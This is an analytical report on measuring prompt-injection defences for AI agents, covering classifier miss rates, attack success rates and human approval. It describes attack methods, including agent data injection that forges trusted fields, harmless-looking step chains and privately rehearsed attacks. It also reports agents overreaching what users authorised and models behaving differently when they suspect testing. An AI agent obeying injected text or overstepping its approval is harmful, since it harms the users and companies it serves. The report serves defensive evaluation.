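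The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which got through. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. None of the three sets consists of injection attacks, though the synthetic leaks resemble what a hijacked agent might try.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but didn't check whether the user's apparent approval covered the action. For example, it accepted a request to "clean up the PR" as approval to overwrite the project's history.

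Anthropic has since designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The classifier also receives more context from trusted software, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, the system missed 12% of them before these changes and 7% after. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

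### Why a stress test found 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues reported that Claude Code's auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions in their test. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They worded many of the requests vaguely and placed permitted targets next to similar ones that were off limits. A request might cover one user's stale job for ticket 4812 when a colleague had a job with nearly the same name.

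The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142. Those misses have two causes:

- **Actions the classifier never received.** The agent made 93 of the changes by editing files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. Of those edits, 51 were unsafe. Often the expected command was missing, so the agent edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items instead.
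- **Actions the classifier misjudged.** It received 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64, or 70.3%.

The 81% therefore covers the whole system, including actions that skip the classifier. Even the 70.3% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's cases of overreach came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues built theirs to be close to the boundary of what the user had authorised. They attribute the gap to this difference in workload, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. They tested one model in a simulated environment, before Anthropic's later changes, and included no prompt injection.

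The result still affects how to read a published miss rate. Deciding whether a job belongs to the user can require the list of jobs and their owners, which auto mode removes because it arrives as a tool result. The classifier seemed to treat the breadth of a command as a warning sign instead. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks accounts for part of that difference. Changing one supplier's bank details is also an action with a single target.

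The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it received (31.9%). Auto mode blocked 13 of the 40 safe service restarts, mostly in production. Blocking a restart or clean-up can prolong the harm that the action was meant to end. If a thief has changed a supplier's account number and the assistant tries to restore the old one, a critic will receive the same kind of edit that caused the problem.

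### Plausible requests, harmless steps and shared weaknesses

An attacker can also write an email that contains little to trigger any of the layers. OpenAI describes one that outside researchers reported in 2025. It read like a follow-up to a meeting, listed ordinary personnel tasks and claimed that the assistant already had permission to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked the assistant to thoroughly research the day's emails about hiring.

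The user's broad request mattered here because asking the assistant to check every relevant source makes an unusual lookup seem like part of the task. There may then be no clear conflict for the instruction hierarchy to settle, and a critic model might conclude that the lookup serves the user's goal. Narrower requests help every layer of defense but make the assistant less convenient.

Attackers can split a harmful action into steps that each look harmless. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger sent Anthropic a working attack of this kind against auto mode. Anthropic replied that a best-effort classifier can't be expected to catch a determined attacker's chain of harmless-looking steps, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access. A critic that receives only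 the current session also can't connect a payment to an edit made to the supplier's record in an earlier session.

A critic may also share the agent's weaknesses. Guo and colleagues paid people to break the instruction hierarchy in their trained model and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks. Adding a monitor that used the same model to check each response reduced this to 7.1%. One would expect a much larger drop if the monitor caught most bad responses independently of the model that wrote them.

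Chrome's critic and planner are both built with Gemini. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, according to Anthropic's description, the classifier used the same model. Giving the critic different information protects it from text that has misled the agent, but doesn't prevent both models from making the same mistake about what a user's request permits.

### Forged facts with no instruction to detect

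In July 2026, Choi and colleagues introduced agent data injection, an attack that leaves the agent's task alone and corrupts the facts it relies on. An agent's data includes facts that software supplies, such as an email's sender, the identifier of a button on a web page, or the record of which tools have run. It also includes text that anyone can write, such as the body of the email. Let I be the agent's instructions, T its trusted data, U its untrusted data and A the attacker's text. The attacker always writes in U, but the effect differs:

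- **Instruction injection:** model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)
- **Agent data injection:** model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In the first case, the model responds as if A were one of its instructions. In the second, it responds as if A were a fact from trusted software.

The attack works because data formats use punctuation to separate fields and records, and a language model interprets that punctuation loosely. Text in an email's body can imitate the structure of a second email from a different sender, and the model may read one message as two. The imitation can even use the wrong punctuation, which a conventional parser would treat as ordinary text. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, this worked in 31% to 43% of tests on JSON, a common data format, and in 33% to 100% of tests on web page data.

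Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on products in use. A planted product review led browsing agents, including Claude in Chrome, to press a purchase button while they were trying to read more reviews. Forged comments made coding agents run a stranger's command because it appeared to come from a project's maintainer. Other forged text made coding agents treat a code change as already reviewed. Several of the products asked for confirmation first, but the requests gave users little information to help them spot the deception.

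Defences against injected instructions did little to stop data injections. On a benchmark of office and banking tasks, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded against the undefended GPT-5.2 agent, which had resisted nearly all of the instruction injections. The model had learned in training to separate instructions from data, but not trusted data from untrusted data. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 because they contain nothing that looks like an order.

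A critic called AlignmentCheck approved 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a person, giving the right reason for only one. It checks whether the agent's action fits the user's task, and the action did. Unlike Chrome's critic, AlignmentCheck reads the agent's entire context, but the extra context doesn't solve the problem when it contains the forgery. A critic that receives only metadata isn't exposed to the forged record, but it can't discover that the agent relied on one.

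Some defences did help. OpenAI's Atlas browser withstood the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. Adding random tags to field names cut the attack success rate on the benchmark to 28.7%, with little disruption to ordinary work. Another system tracks where each value came from. Its strictest version stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.

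The Hacker News found no public report of criminals using the technique. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed to the researchers that the attack was valid, but as of July the researchers had not heard of any fix.

Suppose company policy allows the accounts-payable assistant to accept new bank details only from a supplier's registered contact. A forged record inside a stranger's email could lead the assistant to conclude that the contact had written and that the policy allowed the change, so it would update the account number. A program that takes the sender's address directly from the mail server would avoid this mistake because it doesn't rely on a model to identify the sender.

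## What attack success rates show and what they leave out

Vendors usually use one figure, the attack success rate, to summarize how well these layers work. This is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The two shares can differ greatly for the same agent, and both depend on how hard the attacker tried.

Two tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon produced different attack success rates. In Google's own tests, the model followed injected instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers in that comparison compromised Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks.

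Google's 0.7% may be the worse figure, even though it looks better. If it is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, then at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. If 0.7% measures something else, the two figures can't be compared. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's 217-page safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that he often had no way to tell what a score meant.

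Large gaps are easier to interpret. In the same tracker, attacks succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Details of method could easily explain a difference between 1% and 2%, but are unlikely to explain one between 2% and 94%.

### Attempts and scenarios

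A scenario is a test setup with an agent that has a task and some tools, a place where the attacker can plant text, and a harmful result that counts as a successful attack. Testers usually let the attacker try each scenario many times. The attempt-level rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The attempt-level success rate is 5%. The scenario-level rate, the share of scenarios with at least one success, is 10% if all 50 successes came in one scenario and 100% if five came in each.

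Anthropic publishes both rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September, reports the following results. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.)

| Type of work | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards against injection | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | None | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
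| Coding | 200 | Probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | None | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | None | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | Probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | None | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browsing | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |

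A salesperson could correctly say of the second row that the product stops 98% of attacks, while a critic could just as correctly say that attackers broke into 45% of the scenarios.

Attack success rates also depend on how the attack reaches the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attackers typed into the chat, but higher rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The accounts-payable assistant gets its attacks by email, so a rate for typed attacks is of little use to its owner.

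### The Gray Swan benchmark

Many vendors' figures now come from a benchmark that grew out of a public competition. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which entrants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. In total, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

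To build the benchmark, Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks and kept those that worked well across different models. The edition in Anthropic's September card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. They try to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise systems or make unintended payments. The published score is the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

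| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer in that comparison, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1's 1.0% is an average over different kinds of work. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. In Anthropic's own table above, however, coding is far more vulnerable than screen work. The two tests use different scenarios and attackers, so neither ranking is likely to hold for every product. If the accounts-payable assistant uses structured tool calls for the mailbox but clicks through a bank's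 website to pay, its owner needs figures for both.

Fable 5.1's 1.0% from September and Argon's 2.3% from December aren't comparable either, because Gray Swan regularly updates the benchmark. In the December results, Google's two Gemini 4 models came first, with Anthropic's close behind. Conditions also differ between models within a single edition. Models that contestants attacked in the competitions tend to score worse, because people wrote many of the attacks with them in mind, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. Gray Swan also tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards, while Anthropic understands that other developers' public services may have had some switched on.

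Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and keeps editorial control over them. It also runs private evaluations for AI companies, and the competition paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The public evaluations are still more independent than a vendor's tests of its own product, and they let a buyer compare vendors on the same attacks.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

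Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p, and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that stops 99% of attacks gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

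The formula fits Fable 5.1's benchmark score well. Across 7,124 runs there were five successes, or 0.07%, and the formula turns this into 0.7% at ten attempts and 1.0% at 15, just as published. It fails badly for the coding test. At 2.05% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0205)^200 ≈ 0.984,

which would mean about 39 broken scenarios out of 40. The attacker broke 18.

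An average attack success rate can hide large differences between scenarios. A rate of 2.05% over 8,000 attempts is about 164 successes, and all of them fell in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in about 4.6% of attempts in those 18 scenarios, or about nine times per scenario, and never in the other 22.

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, it was 57.1%. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, so one scenario more or less would have changed either rate by about seven points.

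When successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, the average success rate understates the danger to a company whose agent resembles one of those scenarios. If its agent resembles the unbroken scenarios, repeated attempts add little risk. The company generally doesn't know which kind of agent it has, and an attacker with many possible targets can look for the weak ones.

Clustering also affects when losses occur. Suppose a thief sends an email with a 0.07% success rate to 1,000 companies. The expected number of successes is 0.7, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, there is about a 50% chance that the email succeeds against at least one company. But if all 1,000 companies run the same model with similar instructions, most such emails will succeed against none of them, and an occasional one may succeed against hundreds on the same day. Anthropic makes a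 similar point about one email sent to a thousand inboxes. This should matter more to an insurer or a payment provider than to any single customer.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed test replays a list of known attacks. It is cheap and repeatable, but a defence can do well by recognising the list. An adaptive attack instead runs in a loop:

1. The attacker writes a candidate text.
2. The attacker runs it against the defended agent, or a close copy.
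3. A program or a person scores how close it came to the harmful result.
4. The attacker revises the text and tries again.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr and colleagues in October 2025, changed how developers test defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). The paper retested twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Adaptive attacks, using methods including reinforcement learning, random search and human effort, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

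The attackers had many tries and a good deal of knowledge, so the 90% success rate doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against a defence in use. It does show that the original near-zero rates came mostly from weak attacks. A buyer shown a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks can't tell whether the defence is good or nobody has yet tried to get around it.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google researchers tested defences for Gemini 2.0 against both non-adaptive and adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacks raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that test attacks should be as strong as possible, since weak ones are a poor measure of how susceptible a system is. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained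 a model to attack its latest models because they had saturated the common robustness tests.

Anthropic's coding results show how much the attacker's strength matters. Both attackers in the table are versions of Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, which trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model, with the same probes and 40 scenarios, the success rate rose from 2.05% with the first version to 12.80% with the second, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 18 to 36. An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the defence, so it can get worse without any change to the product.

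Attacks called "adaptive" also differ in how much they were adapted to the system being tested. Gray Swan trained the first Shade attacker on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1. For the browser test, Anthropic developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. Nobody refined those attacks against auto mode, so the 0 of 110 result shows that auto mode stops attacks designed for something else. That result would be more persuasive if the attackers had spent a few weeks trying to beat auto mode specifically.

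### When an older model answers

Some of the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 table were against an older model. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block certain cybersecurity and biology requests, to prevent misuse by its own users. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead, which for cybersecurity is Claude Opus 4.8.

Coding work triggered the cybersecurity classifier so often that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response in the first coding test. Without probes, attacks on those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time, while none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also succeeded only against Opus 4.8, failing on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after a fallback.

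This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 alone would have resisted every attack. The classifier decided which requests went to the older fallback model, Opus 4.8, and may have sent it the harder ones. The attacker had also trained on earlier Claude models, which may have made it better suited to attacking Opus 4.8. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attack success rates were nearly the same, at 0.06% for requests the fallback model answered and 0.07% for the rest.

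The combined rate is the relevant one for a buyer, though, because the product includes the fallback. Leaving out the fallback can make a product look much safer. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's June system card gave Fable 5 an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% in coding. The September card, which counts fallbacks, gives the same model 9.70%. Fallback probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The June rate for Opus 4.8 was only 2.09%, so even a product that always fell back should have scored about 2% in an unchanged test. Something else about the test or the attacker must have changed, which is another reason not to infer a trend from figures in different cards.

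A newer version, Fable 5.2, came out in November and still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. If the older model was the weak point, fewer fallbacks should mean fewer successful injections, but that is a guess until someone repeats the coding test with the new settings.

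### Reading a zero

Zero successes can still be consistent with a rate that matters. Suppose the true success rate is p and an attacker makes n independent attempts. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of n attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3 divided by n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

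The zero attack success rate that Anthropic reported in August for Claude Code is based on 720 injection attempts that Trajectory Labs made across 72 scenarios. If the attempts are treated as independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as the coding results show. If ten attempts at one scenario provide little more evidence than one, the sample size is effectively 72 and the upper bound is about 4%.

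The 0.4% bound is for a single attempt, while the 4% bound is for the share of scenarios that an attacker could break with that much effort. The second is usually more relevant to a company deciding about one agent. Similarly, auto mode's result in the browser test, no successes in 1,100 attempts, gives a bound of 0.3% per attempt but 2.7% when counted by its 110 scenarios.

Even the wider bounds are too optimistic. The rule assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet and that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. But test designers choose scenarios by hand, and future attackers will have read about the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

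Each of the 22 unbroken coding scenarios withstood 200 attempts. But by the rule of three, the success rate in any one of them could still be 1.5% per attempt, and at that rate another 200 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of breaking it.

An attack success rate of zero may also reflect an easy test. In November the security vendor PromptArmor launched a benchmark built on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes this benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Within weeks, Gray Swan's tracker listed a 2.5% attack success rate for Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against these risks, so it has an interest in finding them, but Carbon's earlier zeros did not mean it was immune to attack.

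### Two layers that fail together

Suppose an attack has to fool the agent and also get past a safeguard. Call these events A and B. The chance of both is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second factor is the chance that the safeguard misses an attack that has already fooled the agent. This equals the safeguard's overall miss rate, P(B), only if the two layers fail independently, though people often use P(B) for it. If the agent falls for 10% of attacks and the safeguard misses 10% overall, independent layers would let through 1%. But if the attacks that fool the agent are mostly subtle ones, the safeguard might miss 60% of those, and the two layers would let through 6%.

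Anthropic writes that an attacker would have to defeat auto mode's probes and its critic "independently" to succeed. The attacker does face two obstacles, but multiplying their average miss rates doesn't necessarily give the rate at which attacks get past both.

Anthropic's coding results give a rough idea of the second factor for probes. Dividing the success rate with probes by the rate without them gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probes let through:

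| Model, with reasoning on | Attacker | Without probes | With probes | Share the probes let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | First | 9.26% | 2.05% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Stronger | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Stronger | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Stronger | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stronger | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The probes stopped most of the attacks that would have worked on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those that would have worked on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant of the four models without probes, but slightly less resistant than Fable 5.1 when both had them. It may be that only subtle attacks fool Sonnet 5, and that these also get past the probes. Or the probes may work better on some models than others, since they read each model's internal activity. The published rates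 aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but either way, a safeguard's performance on one model is poor evidence of its performance on another. In the screen-operation test, the probes made no difference to Fable 5.1's attack success rate.

The auto mode result for browsing is also less impressive when we count only the attacks that succeed without safeguards. There were 29 of these in 1,100 attempts, spread across ten scenarios. The agent refused the rest by itself, so those attempts are almost no evidence of whether auto mode would have caught them. Auto mode was therefore tested on roughly 29 attacks. It stopped all 29, but it could still miss 10% of the attacks that fool the agent, or as many as 26% if we should count the ten scenarios instead of the 29 attacks.

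The 7% miss rate from Apollo Research's red-teaming of auto mode has a related limit, because it comes from synthetic attacks. To calculate how often an attack would get past both the agent and auto mode, one would need to know how often auto mode misses attacks that have already beaten a current agent. A vendor can measure this directly by collecting those attacks and running the safeguard on them, and a buyer should ask for the result.

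### Whether the tests are harsher than real attacks

Anthropic calls the threat model in its coding and screen tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker optimises against the exact scenarios in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers typically don't know how the target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt raises the risk of detection. Anthropic regards the stronger Shade attacker as a stress test rather than an estimate of expected danger.

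This argument has a lot of merit. An attacker targeting the accounts-payable assistant doesn't know its standing instructions, approval rules or the other emails it will read that morning. They may never learn whether an attempt failed because the model refused, a filter caught it or the email went to spam. Two hundred strange invoices from one sender would also attract attention in most finance departments. The searches of the public web described earlier found mostly pranks and crude attempts, with little sign of anyone optimising attacks at this level.

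The point about knowledge is weaker than it looks, however, because many companies use the same few models, often inside products that anyone can buy. A thief can set up a similar assistant, rehearse against it in private and send only the attempt that worked, so the target's logs contain one email instead of 200. The rehearsal won't match the real deployment exactly, but attacks carry over from one system to another. Gray Swan chose its 1,804 attacks because they worked across different models, and some attacks that Anthropic developed on Opus 4.7 still worked on Fable 5.1 when it ran without safeguards.

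Attackers who do get a response can also do much better than a single-attempt test suggests. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models in which Cisco compared one-message attacks with conversations:

| Model | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
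| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |

More turns don't always help the attacker. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks on three Amazon models succeeded less often than single-turn ones. Cisco's attackers also typed directly to the model, which someone who can only send an email cannot do. The comparison applies better to an assistant that answers suppliers' emails, since each reply gives the attacker information and another turn.

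In other respects, tests can understate the risk. They usually count an attack as successful when the agent follows an injected instruction, so a low success rate may not reflect how the agent handles forged facts like those Choi and colleagues used. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which would make published attack success rates too low. Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 expressed that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

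The adaptive rates per attempt probably overstate the danger from an ordinary malicious email, which its sender has not tuned to the agent. It would therefore be wrong to read the 12.80% as the chance that the next email succeeds. The scenario-level rates are a better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve, who can rehearse and needs only one success. Attacks succeeded in 36 of 40 coding scenarios despite probes, so it would be reckless to assume that no working attack exists against a particular coding agent.

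Neither rate gives the chance of a loss in a year. To estimate that, the company also needs to know how many attacks it will receive and how good they will be. Its records are a poor basis for predicting either, because they list only the attacks its filters caught.

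## Asking a person to approve actions

A company can make the agent wait for a person's approval instead of relying on a model to stop a harmful action. But people approve some harmful actions and reject some harmless ones, so human approval has error rates just as a classifier does.

### What 1,053 testers missed

Anthropic published a measurement of the human miss rate in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode then had to judge the same commands:

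| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

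Using both auto mode and the testers would have helped very little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

The 13.6% does not measure human attention in general. The testers worked in an artificial environment instead of on their own projects, so approving a bad command did them no harm, and a developer guarding a real database would probably do better. But the swapped command was clearly dangerous, while a real attacker would try to make it fit the task. Obvious danger is also easier for a classifier to detect. Auto mode did much worse in Ji and colleagues' stress test, where the danger depended on exactly what the user had authorised. Anthropic sells the classifier that performed best in the comparison. The company also did not report how often the testers rejected harmless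 commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This difference is consistent with the earlier evidence, but users choose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval because their work is riskier.

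### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. Users' settings are better evidence that they tire of approving actions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

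*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Some tools treat repeated approval as a sign that the user wants to allow an action permanently. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that it may reflect fatigue instead. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the only alternative to constant requests that commercial agents tend to offer is approval by another model, which users can't always control.

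### Approving plans and approving steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, but 3% of individual permission prompts. The higher rate suggests that people read the plans, though it isn't a detection rate for attacks, since people also reject plans because they prefer another approach. A plan describes an outcome the user cares about, while a permission prompt may contain only a line of code from the middle of the work.

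The design lesson is to ask people for a few meaningful decisions instead of many small ones. Reducing the number isn't enough, as Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found. In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task:

- People who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven.
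- When a model cleared eight harmless actions and people decided on the other ten, they blocked 53.9%.
- People who set standing rules in advance blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

Eighteen actions may be too few to cause much fatigue, so these results don't contradict the decline after 50 prompts. They show that people can approve the wrong thing even when the prompts are few and written in plain language.

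Having the user approve a plan before the agent reads any outside text keeps an attacker from influencing the plan, but the plan can't include facts the agent hasn't found yet. A clerk who approves "process today's supplier mail" hasn't approved a new account number that arrives in one of the emails. Changing the supplier's account number needs separate approval when the agent proposes it. Most agents let users check only the finished result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), and by then a payment has already been sent.

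### Facts the agent cannot write

Even an attentive person will approve the wrong action if the approval prompt only repeats what a deceived agent has concluded. The agent data injection attacks described earlier exploited this weakness. According to The Hacker News, a browser agent asked to click an element without identifying it or giving a reason, while coding assistants displayed sensible reasoning based on forged facts.

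People rarely notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. The researchers concluded that a useful warning has to interrupt the work and be easy to verify.

Better information helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. In an example close to accounts payable from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in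 the request itself shows that the file contains more than the totals.

Eighty people each made 12 decisions about requests like this, half of them harmful, using one of four screens:

| What the screen contained | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
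| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. Trusted software supplied this information by recording what the agent did, so it didn't depend on the agent's account. Only 20 people used each screen, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The better screens also took about twice as long to read as the short description, which is another reason to use them sparingly. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all requests in the test were harmful, and people may be less alert in a job where nearly every request is genuine.

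Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, designed an approval screen for browser agents that takes nothing from the agent's description:

1. Before the agent submits a form, trusted software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form itself, ignoring the button's label and the model's summary.
2. It marks any recipient or amount that the user never mentioned.
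3. It displays these facts in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't write, with "Deny" as the default.
4. When the form goes out, the software compares the recipient and amount with the approved values and cancels the action if either has changed.

In tests across several models with a simulated approver, this design cut the attack success rate to zero. This is good evidence that the card contains the facts needed to spot an attack, but the tests didn't measure whether tired people would read them.

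### A precedent in European payment law

European banks already have to tie an approval to particular facts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this dynamic linking. It applies to online payments that require strong authentication, which means confirming the payer's identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. The rule has four parts:

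- The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The bank's system generates an approval code specific to that amount and payee.
- The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

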